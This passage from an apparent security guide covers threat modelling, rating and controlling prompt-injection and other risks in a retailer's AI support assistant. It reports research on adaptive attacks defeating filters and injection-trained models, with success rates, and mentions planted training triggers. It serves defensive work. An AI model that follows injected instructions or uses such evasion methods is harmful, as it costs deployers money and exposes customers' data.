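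Two recent schemes for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, cover even less of what the retailer needs. One, a draft Anthropic published in 2026, rates how much a jailbreak helps with cyberattacks, how widely it applies, and how easily attackers can find and use it. A technique can therefore lose its rating once ordinary tools offer the same help. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, and the disclosure of system prompts from that of its jailbreak work.

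The other scheme comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scheme's first version also rates how much cyberattackers gain, and that the forum advises against relying on it during the comment period, which ends on 21 December.

These schemes help model developers decide how urgently to respond to a technique. But the harm to a company also depends on what its product can do. Resilient Cyber compares the same jailbreak in a customer service chatbot and in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems, and calls the two risks "categorically different". A founding member of AIVSS wrote the article, but the point doesn't depend on any particular scoring system.

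For the retailer, the largest gap in these ratings is errors that no attacker caused. Severity tables and CVSS rate flaws that an attacker can exploit, so they don't cover a model that misstates the returns policy without being attacked (T5). A security response team can reasonably limit its work this way, because it can't issue a patch for every wrong answer. But T5 still costs the retailer money, so the review has to include it even if the company's severity table doesn't.

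### T1, T2 and T5 compared

The table below gives illustrative ratings for three threats to the draft assistant before the team adds any controls. The CVSS scores are for a simple attack by someone with a customer account, with the assistant, the order database and the payment service counted as one system. T1 causes a low loss of integrity. T2 causes a high loss of confidentiality, because the order lookup can read every customer's order.

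| Method | T1: refund by e-mail | T2: leaked order | T5: misstated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact × likelihood | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| CVSS 4.0 | 5.3, medium | 7.1, high | No score |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 8.0, high | 8.8, high | No score |
| Microsoft's severity table | No clear match | Critical | Not a security flaw |
| Microsoft's 2026 proposal | Below T2 | First | Below T2, unless the team counts total losses |

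T2 ranks first under every method, so the choice of method mainly affects the other two findings. AIVSS raises T1 to the same band as T2 because it applies the same uplift factors to both.

T1 fits poorly in Microsoft's severity table because the customer gets a refund on her own order. She doesn't steal another user's data or act on another user's behalf, yet the attack does more than influence the model's output. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover, but a retailer that copied the table would need to add a row for attacks in which a user cheats the company.

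Only the methods that can rate harm without an attacker give T5 a rating. It scores 10 out of 25, higher than T1, mainly because the team expects mistakes to be common. If a company allowed only CVSS scores in its tracking system, it would have to leave T5's score blank, and someone sorting the list by score might never see the finding.

### A rating rule for the retailer

The retailer's team could rate a finding by first considering the worst effect the tool permissions allow, then who can reach the entry point, whether the effect can be reversed and how sure the team is. This doesn't need a formula. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA's directive replaced CVSS-driven deadlines with a decision-tree method called SSVC, and OWASP is helping to adapt that method for AI agents.

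To rate a finding's worst effect, the team assumes that the model does whatever an attacker wants, or makes the worst mistake it could, and works out how much harm its tools would allow in a day. The team counts only limits set in code or on a key, not instructions in the prompt. Microsoft applies a similar principle to Windows, where it rates a flaw higher if an attacker can combine it with intended behaviour to cause a more serious kind of flaw. For the retailer, the top level could be harm to other customers or a loss of more than $10,000 in a day, the middle level a loss between $500 and $10,000, and the low level anything smaller.

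Reach determines the order of threats within a level. Threats that any customer can cause come first, then those that require an employee's login, then those that require access to a supplier. A mistake with no attacker belongs in the first group, because it can happen without anyone breaking into anything.

**Reversibility.** If two threats have the same level and reach, the one with effects that the retailer can't undo comes first. The retailer can correct a help article and may be able to recover some wrongly paid refunds, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger.

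**Confidence.** The team records high confidence if someone has reproduced the problem in the product, medium if there is good evidence from a similar system, and low if the threat rests mainly on reasoning. Confidence doesn't change the order, but it helps the team decide whether to begin with a fix or with a test of whether the threat is real.

This is how the rule would order four of the threats, assuming that testers have already reproduced T1 and T2.

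| Order | Threat | Worst effect in the draft | Reach | Reversible? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2: leaked order | Top: any customer's order details | Any customer | No | High |
| 2= | T1: refund by e-mail | Top: $100,000 a day if 1% of conversations each produce a $200 refund | Any customer | Partly | High |
| 2= | T5: misstated policy | Top: the same loss if a bad prompt edit spreads the mistake | No attacker needed | Partly | Medium |
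| 4 | T4: planted behaviour | Top: the same loss if enough people learn the trigger | Someone who can influence the provider's training data | Partly | Low |

All four threats are at the top level, which is the difficulty with Microsoft's proposal. Reach and reversibility separate most of them, and a measured rate can rank T1 against T5. The order of those two hardly matters here, because the same refund check covers both.

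Likelihood still affects the response to a finding. If the assistant misstates the policy several times a day, the retailer needs a check in code, since employees couldn't catch every mistake. For an error that happens 18 times a year, an employee who can contact the affected customer and put things right may be enough.

Teams will also disagree about whether they can lower a rating. Anthropic's draft lets people raise the calculated level but not lower it. This protects ratings from pressure to ship, but it could leave the retailer with too many findings at the top level. The retailer could instead allow a lower rating only if someone can point to a changed permission or a tested control. For example, if the payment service itself capped the assistant's refunds at a total of $5,000 a day, T1 and T5 would drop to the middle level, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

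The thresholds in this rule are choices, and two engineers could still apply them differently. Before relying on the rule, the retailer could ask two people to rate the same ten findings separately and compare the results. If they often disagreed about the worst effect, it would probably be because the diagram doesn't clearly show what each key permits.

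## Controls, tests and the release decision

Engineers address the findings in order of their ratings. Each finding then needs a requirement that someone can implement, a test that the product can fail, and finally a decision about release.

A requirement has to be specific enough to test, like a threat statement. For T1, the refund by e-mail, the team could write, "The conversation service refuses any refund on an order more than 30 days old, whatever the model requests." A tester can request a refund on a 31-day-old order and check whether the refund is paid.

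The requirement applies to the service because engineers can finish that work, whereas a ticket to stop the model from following instructions from untrusted sources could stay open for years. Bazinska and colleagues describe a model's weaknesses as "insecure features" rather than bugs, because the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes a model both useful and easy to attack.

### The two kinds of control

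Some controls make a bad outcome less likely. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, filter out suspicious text before it reaches the model, or mark outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. Other controls limit the harm a bad outcome can do. They include narrow permissions, human approval, spending caps, and designs that separate the part of a system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts.

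A reviewer can tell preventive controls from damage-limiting ones by assuming that an attacker has already fooled the model completely. A spending cap still works in that case, but a filter has already failed. Microsoft wants teams to focus on limiting the "blast radius", the damage one failure can do, and regards some residual risk as normal in an AI system. But its list of mitigations mixes both kinds of control, so a team could adopt several and still have none that works once an attacker fools the model.

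### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker instead watches how the defence responds and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, using automated search, specially trained attacking models and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' published tests. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

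In two of the defences, the developer changes the prompt, either by marking part of the text or by repeating the user's request. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, still failed to stop 71% of adaptive attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also tested with a fixed set of prompts, so their chatbot's improvement may not hold against adaptive attacks.

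Nasr and colleagues assumed strong attackers, who had ample computing power and, when attacking filters, could use the filter's confidence score, which a customer of the retailer would never see. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic attacker, who sees only whether an attack worked and gets six rounds to improve it. A dishonest customer could get similar feedback by checking whether the refund arrived. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from zero for a fixed attack to 28.0%, but it reached only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This weaker attacker therefore achieves less, but more than the fixed test suggests.

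PIGuard did worst on open tasks, where the user lets outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Adaptive attacks on these tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. On an open task, an attacker can write ordinary-looking information instead of a command, which gives a filter little to detect. The support assistant's task is open because the customer's e-mail determines what it should do.

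Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The retailer could install one, but it shouldn't lower T1's rating for doing so.

### Stronger training

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for training. Meta SecAlign's developers had used simple, fixed attacks and kept the model close to its original version, which was easy to fool. Chen and colleagues instead kept it close to the answers the original model gives when nobody has tampered with the input. They also had another model rewrite each training attack, trying 240 versions to find the most effective. They created these attacks while training a small model, then reused them to train a larger one.

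An automated attacker then made 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in seven cases (8.8%), compared with 78.8% when the researchers trained the same model by Meta SecAlign's method and 81.3% with neither kind of training. The model's performance on ordinary work hardly changed across nine benchmarks. The drop in successful attacks fits a lesson Nasr and colleagues drew from image recognition, where meaningful protection came only from training against attacks that developers strengthened during training.

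The developers ran these tests themselves. The tests assume an honest user and a hostile document, so they don't cover T1, where the customer is the attacker. The method would help more against instructions hidden in a help article. The retailer also can't retrain a hosted model, but it could ask its provider how well the model resists attack after several hundred adaptive attempts at one task.

### Separating reading from acting

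Other designs assume that an attacker may fool a model, so they keep that model away from the tools. In CaMeL (2025), the best known of these, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. Whatever it extracts goes into a variable, a labelled container whose contents the planning model never sees. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where the values came from and whether the rules allow the call to use them.

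FIDES is a similar design in which the planning model may open a variable when it needs to. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that once the planner has read untrusted text, the system treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too, and may block them or ask a person.

For the support assistant, the retailer itself would have to write the plan, because the person making the request may be the attacker. A quarantined model could read the e-mail and return an order number and one of a few labels, such as "refund", "delivery" or "other". Ordinary code would carry out the remaining steps. An attacker who fooled the model could get the label "refund", but anyone could get that label by asking for a refund.

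Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses similar reasoning to define relative security formally. An agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the same system wouldn't leak with a model that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this definition if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes every tool an injection could call. If the system removes the tools any later, an injected call can get through first. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker can't learn anything from timing.

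The support assistant begins by reading an untrusted e-mail, so this rule would leave it without a refund tool. The proofs also cover only leaks, such as T2, and only agents with a fixed plan. They don't cover T1, in which the retailer loses money but no data, or the draft assistant, whose model picks its own tools. Dongol points out that a system that blocks every call is trivially secure, so a team has to check separately that the product still works.

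Some designs that separate reading from acting still depend on a control that only makes a successful attack less likely. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the part that acts receives only a short hint from the part that reads. *Twin Agent* calls this "secure-by-design", but the design relies on the assumption that a short injection will rarely both fool the model and get past a detector. A reviewer should look for such assumptions before treating a design as a firm limit on harm.

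### The cost in lost function

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which an agent must change its plan along the way, for example to fetch a login code from an e-mail. The outside text in these tasks also contains harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow. These are some of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
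|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks any departure from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use at each stage | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks where data came from | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The test puts it at a disadvantage because every task requires a change of plan, whereas only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. The low attack rates are weak evidence of security because they come from one fixed attack on older models.

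The losses are smaller on AgentDojo's more predictable tasks. Kolluri and colleagues cite designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reducing task completion by up to 30%. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent and a newer design called ROPE, which several of the same researchers developed, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Progent's loss in the table is nearly 47 points, so the loss depends heavily on how predictable the work is.

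The retailer can estimate its own loss by counting how many of 500 old e-mails fit none of the fixed labels. If 15% didn't fit, employees would have to handle 7,500 conversations a day. That may be too many for the retailer to run the whole assistant this way. It could still use a fixed route for refunds and let the model write the other replies more freely.

### Testing behaviour that varies

The refund check is ordinary code, so testers can bypass the model and send requests straight to the refund tool. They would try orders that are 30 and 31 days old, an order that the retailer has already refunded and an order belonging to someone else. The code should give the same answer every time, so one run of each case is usually enough.

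The model needs repeated trials. Suppose testers send 300 different e-mails and the model never requests an improper refund. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

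If 2,000 conversations a day concern refunds, a 1% bound allows up to 20 failures a day. The team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The e-mails also have to resemble real ones and differ from each other. If testers run 30 e-mails ten times each, they get 300 results but have sampled only 30 e-mails. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the share of similar e-mails that would fail at least once in ten runs is about 10%.

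The 1% bound covers only e-mails like those tested, and an attacker will look for one that is different, as happened in the adaptive attacks on PIGuard. The team therefore also needs testers who know what the controls are and can keep changing their approach. In part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. If testers fail to break the product, the record should state what they tried and for how long, because one person's failure proves little about whether another would succeed.

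Scoring mistakes can also distort the results. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that a standard scoring method had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. The method looks for a telltale word, so it would find "cat" inside "indicate". T1 is easier to score because the log records whether the model requested a refund.

### Working T1 to its end

The date check stops T1 as the team first wrote it. It doesn't stop a customer who falsely claims that a new kettle arrived broken, and the check itself might contain a bug. The team therefore adds a cap of 20 automatic refunds an hour across the whole assistant. With a limit of $200 on each refund, the most the retailer can lose is:

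20 × $200 = $4,000 an hour, until someone intervenes

A full day at that rate without intervention costs $96,000, only slightly less than the $100,000 the team estimated for the draft. The cap gives staff time to react, so it's of little use without an alert.

A daily limit restricts losses during the hours when nobody reacts. Suppose the assistant normally pays about 150 refunds a day, averaging $50, for a total of $7,500. The retailer could allow $9,000 in any 24 hours and require approval for everything beyond that. An attack at full speed would reach this limit in a little over two hours. The limit would also stop an attacker who took ten refunds an hour and never reached the hourly cap. The most the retailer could lose in a day without anyone's approval would be $9,000, which moves T1 from the top level of its rating rule to the middle one.

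To enforce the hourly cap of 20 refunds, the payment service should keep a single count over any 60 minutes. If the count reset every clock hour, an attacker could take 20 refunds at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. If the retailer ran five copies of the conversation service and each kept its own count, the real cap would be 100.

These are the requirements for T1 and the tests that go with them.

| Requirement | Test | Result needed |
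|---|---|---|
| The service refuses a refund if the order is too old, belongs to someone else or already has a refund | Send each forbidden request straight to the refund tool | The service refuses every one |
| The payment service allows 20 automatic refunds in any 60 minutes and $9,000 in any 24 hours | Send 25 valid requests at once, then repeat across the turn of the hour; test the daily total separately | It pays 20, and the rest wait for approval |
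| An employee approves unusual refunds: more than $200, a customer's second in 90 days, or a damage claim above $50 | Submit one of each | No money moves before approval |
| An alert reaches the employee on call after 15 refunds in an hour | Hold an unannounced drill at night | The employee switches off automatic refunds within 30 minutes |
| The model's rate of improper requests doesn't rise after a change | Run the same 300 e-mails after every change to the model, prompt or tools | The count stays within a limit set beforehand |

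The last row is the regression test, which checks that a change hasn't brought back an old problem. A rise from 3 to 6 improper requests in 300 could easily be chance, but a rise from 3 to 12 probably isn't. The team should fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance, because results vary between runs and someone could otherwise repeat the test until it passes. It should also add any new successful attack to the test set.

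The employee on call needs a switch that turns off automatic refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions. Microsoft lists rate limits and switching off features among the responses a team should design in advance.

### Approval fatigue

Approval becomes less reliable when people have to give it often. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many security prompts begin approving them without careful thought. They didn't measure the effect themselves, and their experiments assume that a person would stop every malicious action, which is doubtful if that person is tired of prompts.

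Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approval requests a better design can avoid. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES, which asked only when an action broke its data rules, needed about 19 while completing a similar share of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also let a person vouch for a whole source, such as an e-mail listing ten jobs, instead of approving ten separate actions. The retailer shouldn't do this with customers' e-mails, because an employee who vouched for an attacker's e-mail would cause the agent to trust its text.

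If 30 unusual refunds a day need approval, an employee has time to compare each one with the order record. If the team also required approval for every voucher and apology, the queue might grow to 1,000 requests a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the afternoon.

The retailer can measure how often employees approve bad requests by slipping fake ones into the queue and counting how many get approved. If employees caught all 60 fakes in a month, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 5%, but only for requests like those in the test.

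The approval must also cover only the exact action. In Dongol's example, a user approves a reply, but the system then allows any one message to be sent. An injected message containing private data uses up that permission, so the approved reply never goes out. The retailer's employee should therefore approve a specific amount on a specific order, and the service should pay exactly that.

### The release decision

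One product can contain features with very different risks, so the team should decide on each feature separately.

| Outcome | When to choose it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The worst effect is tolerable with permanent controls in place | Passed code tests for every top-level finding, a model failure rate below an agreed figure, and logs from which an engineer can explain a test action |
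| Ship with limits | The worst effect is tolerable only with a cap, an approval step or a restricted launch | All of the above, plus a test of each limit, a timed drill of the alert and a date for reviewing the limits |
| Hold | A known fix or test could make the feature acceptable, but nobody has finished it | A note of what is missing and what result would end the hold |
| Drop the feature | The worst effect is still intolerable after redesign, or the necessary limits would make the feature useless | The designs the team considered and the harm that remained in each |

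Shipping with residual risk also requires a recorded acceptance from someone with the authority to give it.

The team should consider the last row early, before anyone announces a launch date. Microsoft advises teams to set clear boundaries on what a system must never do, and to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm to people instead of accepting the risk by default.

The support assistant's features could receive all four outcomes between them. Replies about a customer's own order can ship, because the lookup tool now returns only orders from the matched account and has rejected every test request for someone else's. Refunds can ship with the limits above and a review after 30 days. Memory is on hold until someone tests whether the assistant can repeat a customer's claim in a later conversation as the retailer's policy. The team drops the option to e-mail any address,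 since the assistant only needs to reply to the customer.

At the 30-day review, the retailer may want to loosen the refund limits. Raising the hourly cap to 30 would raise the possible loss to $6,000 an hour, so the team would need evidence that honest customers are reaching the current cap and that staff respond to alerts in time. Another 300 clean trials of the model wouldn't be enough, because the cap limits losses from attacks that nobody has thought to test.

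## Giving every finding an owner

The refund limits protect the retailer only if someone builds them, answers the alert at night and decides at the 30-day review whether to keep them. A finding's owner needs both the responsibility for this work and the means to do it, but with AI products these often belong to different people. T3 (the altered help article) may sit in a security engineer's queue for months because she can't change who publishes articles, and the content manager who could change that in a day may never see the ticket.

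### Why AI findings end up without an owner

Companies tend to divide an AI product among several departments. Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, describes the split in ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* (2026). Data scientists own the model, an operations team owns its deployment, a product team builds it into the product, and lawyers own compliance. Security staff come last and have to protect systems they neither designed nor fully control.

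Some fixes have to come from outside the company. Only the model provider could remove T4, a behaviour that someone planted during training, and the provider's engineers don't read the retailer's tickets.

A weakness can also be in a platform that many products share. Suppose the retailer later sends all its AI traffic through one internal gateway, which stores every prompt in full. The teams behind the support assistant, the e-mail summariser and the product-description tool each record the problem and rate it for their own product, but none of them can change the gateway. Its engineers receive three findings, each rated as modest, and may not notice that all three concern the same store, which holds the whole company's prompts.

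With T3, another team controls the data. The assistant's engineers know that 40 employees can edit help articles, but publishing rights belong to the content team. That team may think of the articles as web pages rather than as input to a system that advises customers.

T5, the misstated returns policy, has no attacker, so a security response team may reject it as outside its remit. The product team may then log it as a quality complaint and rank it below new features. The same could happen to a finding that the assistant treats customers worse when their English is poor.

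Other findings have no full fix. Engineers can't completely stop the model from following instructions in e-mails, so a ticket for that problem will stay open indefinitely, and an engineer whose manager counts closed tickets has good reason to pass it to someone else.

### What Cobalt's tests found

Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a client's system. The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, analyses more than 16,500 of these tests, carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings from AI tests as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

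At these rates, 100 AI findings would include 32 high-risk ones, about 20 of which would still be open. In Cobalt's tests overall, 100 findings would include only 12 high-risk ones, fixed or open.

Cyentia Institute also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. That figure can't be compared fairly with the 38%, which seems to pool findings from every AI test, so a few organisations with long backlogs could lower it. The previous year's figures, in Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), allow a better comparison. Organisations had fixed 69% of serious findings overall and 21% of those in generative AI applications.

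Cobalt reported 32% in both 2025 and 2026, but the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that anything stayed the same. The 2025 figure is the share of AI tests that turned up a serious flaw, while the 2026 figure is the share of AI findings that testers rated high risk.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low resolution rate largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. He recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't count the open findings by cause.

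Cobalt's own survey suggests that the models are only part of the problem. *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that improper output handling accounted for 41% of the AI incidents organisations had experienced, and prompt injection for 34%. A company can usually fix output handling in its own code. However, the mix of open findings may differ from the mix of incidents reported in a survey.

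### No owner, no fix or a late fix

An unresolved finding can be open for quite different reasons, and a resolution rate doesn't distinguish them.

| Reason | What the ticket shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | No name, or the name of someone who can't change the control | A manager with authority over the teams involved assigns it |
| No fix | An owner and working limits, but a weakness that remains | A risk acceptance with an end date |
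| Late fix | An owner who knows what to change, and a due date that has passed | More time for the work, or a higher priority |

Late fixes are common in Cobalt's data for software of every kind. The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve a high-risk finding, though many organisations aim for seven days. Senior managers may not realise how often fixes are late. In the survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently meets its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed.

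The age of the findings could also explain part of the low rate for AI. Many companies have only recently begun to test AI products, so they have had less time to fix the flaws they found. If so, the rise from 21% to 38% may partly reflect companies fixing older findings.

Before appointing owners, a company would do well to mark each of its open AI findings as lacking an owner, time or a fix. If it blames the whole backlog on missing owners, it might appoint people who still have no time or no fix. Someone who knows the teams could mark 50 tickets in an afternoon.

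### What the ownership surveys asked

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams take the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organisations. The figure comes from an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Some respondents were describing their own team and may have overstated how much it leads.

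By contrast, a survey by Acuvity, which sells AI security products, found that chief information officers lead AI security in 29% of enterprises, according to Security Magazine. Chief data officers lead it in 17%, infrastructure teams in 15% and chief information security officers, in fourth place, in 14.5%.

Both results could be true, because a security team can do the daily work while a chief information officer is formally responsible. But whoever leads AI security in general may not be able to fix a particular finding. The retailer could be among the 53% and still have nobody to deal with T3.

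The Alliance's survey also suggests which findings will wait longest for an owner. Data exposure was the top security concern for 52% of respondents, compared with 12% for model tampering and 10% for data poisoning. Many of these companies would find a willing owner for T2 (the leaked order) sooner than for T3 or T4.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts rated how responsible seven types of actor are for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They answered in up to three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other experts' answers and reasons.

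Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Deployers, which include the retailer, had moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

The experts rated whole categories of risk to society, such as attacks on AI systems, and types of organisation rather than teams inside one. Their ratings are therefore not a reason for a retailer to leave T1 (the refund by e-mail) to its model provider. Each rating also combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation. A provider could score 5 because its model makes injection possible, even though it has no access to the retailer's refund tool.

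Some of the experts made this objection too. One argued that security weaknesses lie in the deployed system, not the model, because "no system is expected to secure itself". Another, with experience at a deployer, held deployers primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the supplier, decide what to log and set who has access. These are individual comments, but a company can apply the second as a general rule by assigning responsibility to whoever has control.

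Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility but none of them holds it. They say disagreements about who is responsible are largely about values, so more data won't settle them. A company therefore has to choose a rule for assigning responsibility and write it down.

### Duties in the UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government wrote it partly as the basis for a global standard, and ETSI's standard uses nearly the same roles and wording. In January, techUK said in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that an update would soon bring the code into line with the standard.

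Both documents give most of the work to three roles, and one organisation can hold several.

| Role | Who has it | For the support assistant | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model provider, and the retailer for the system it built around the model | Test before release; tell operators about threats it can't resolve |
| System operator | Anyone who deploys an AI system in their own infrastructure | The retailer | Test before deployment; keep logs; pass on warnings to end-users |
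| Data custodian | Anyone who controls permissions for the data and its integrity | The content team for help articles, the order-system team for orders | Keep an inventory of the data; control its versions; protect it |

The retailer should accept the roles of both developer and operator, though its position looks simpler in the table. In the UK government's examples, an organisation that only uses other companies' AI components is likely to be an operator, while one that creates an AI system for in-house use is likely to be a developer. The retailer bought the model but wrote the prompts, the tools and the conversation service, and the definition of a developer includes anyone who creates an AI system. If the retailer called itself only an operator, nobody would have the developer's duty to keep an audit trail of those prompts, because the provider didn't write them.

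The data custodian role is useful for T3 because it lets the retailer give the content team a security duty. One duty ETSI gives custodians is to check that a system's use suits the sensitivity of the data "it was trained on", but this excludes the help articles because the model wasn't trained on them. The retailer can state in its own policy that the duty also covers text the assistant retrieves.

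The UK code probably doesn't cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them. A retailer that buys access through such a reseller should make sure it can also reach the model's developer.

### When the developer can't resolve a threat

If a developer finds a threat that it can't resolve, both documents require the developer to tell system operators, so that they can include the threat in their own threat models. Operators must then tell end-users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it.

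For the assistant, the provider might warn the retailer that the model can't reliably ignore instructions in an e-mail, but publishing the text of a working attack would help only attackers. The end-users are the retailer's customers and support staff. The retailer could tell customers that the assistant sometimes misstates policies and show them where to find the official terms.

This duty passes information along the supply chain to people who have less and less power to act on it, such as customers, who can't fix anything. The provision also sets no deadline and doesn't call for a named person, so a company could forward a warning correctly and still leave the finding without an owner. A separate provision requires operators to apply controls to the risks they identify, taking cost and their own risk tolerance into account, so the retailer still has work to do after it passes the warning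 on.

The wording is weaker where an outside company is responsible for a risk. Operators "should" obtain assurance that the company can deal with it, which is only a recommendation, since these documents use "shall" for requirements. ETSI does require developers to have contingency plans for when they can't provide an update, and the retailer can ask its provider what those plans are.

### What a supplier accepts as a vulnerability

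ETSI requires both developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw. The provider needs one, and so does the retailer, because a customer may be the first to notice that the assistant has revealed someone else's order.

A supplier might not treat every AI finding as a vulnerability. Under rules like those in Microsoft's severity table, it would probably reject T5 as a security report. It could also respond to a report of T1 that the refund tool belongs to the retailer.

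That answer would be fair, and the retailer should expect it. The supplier is more likely to accept a report about something it controls, such as one customer's data appearing in another customer's replies, or a trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour in a plain test without the retailer's tools.

Many software companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty rules determine which reports a supplier will pay for, but its contract with a customer determines what it owes that customer. A rejected bounty claim shows only that the flaw fell outside the rules, and the flaw may still be causing the assistant to lose money.

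Before launch, whoever manages the contract should get written answers to a few questions:

- Does the disclosure policy cover the model's behaviour, or only the supplier's servers and accounts?
- Where should a customer send a report about behaviour that the policy excludes?
- How soon will the supplier reply, and will it give a reason if it declines to act?
- May the customer run attacks against the model to test its own product?
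- How much notice will the supplier give before it changes or withdraws a model version?

ETSI partly supports the last request. It recommends that developers help operators assess model changes, for example by offering preview access and APIs with fixed versions.

### Assigning a finding

The retailer's team starts with the control that would stop or limit the harm, and asks who can change it without another team's permission. For T1, the assistant's engineers can add the date check to the conversation service, but only the payments engineers can add a cap to the payment service. The finding therefore needs a separate piece of work from each team.

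One person should still be accountable for the whole finding. For T1 this could be the assistant's engineering lead, who doesn't have to build the cap but must confirm that it exists and has passed its test. If the ticket named both teams, each could reasonably assume the other was checking.

The retailer shouldn't treat someone as the owner until that person has agreed. The owner confirms that they can get the change made, have time for it and can meet the due date. If nobody agrees within five working days, the finding goes to the lowest-ranking manager in charge of all the teams involved. For a dispute between the assistant's engineers and the content team, that might be the chief operating officer. Teams will settle many disputes earlier to avoid taking them that far.

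The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to identify which teams own the development, deployment and protection of each AI system, and who makes decisions about its risks. The retailer should also record who owns each source of data the model reads. If it listed only the roles above, it would miss T3, because the content team does none of those jobs.

When a weakness is in a shared platform, the platform's lead owns one main finding, and each product team links its own ticket to it. The main finding's rating should reflect the combined exposure of all the products. For example, three teams might each rate the gateway's stored prompts as a moderate problem, although one stolen password could expose the prompts from all three teams' products.

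A supplier-side finding becomes two tickets with different owners. The person who manages the contract owns the first, which is a report to the supplier. The report gives the model version, the full context with customers' details removed, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. This ticket closes when the supplier fixes the flaw or declines to. Whoever can change the product owns the second ticket, which is for a local limit and closes when the limit passes its test. Work on the limit should start at once, because the supplier may take months to answer or never answer.

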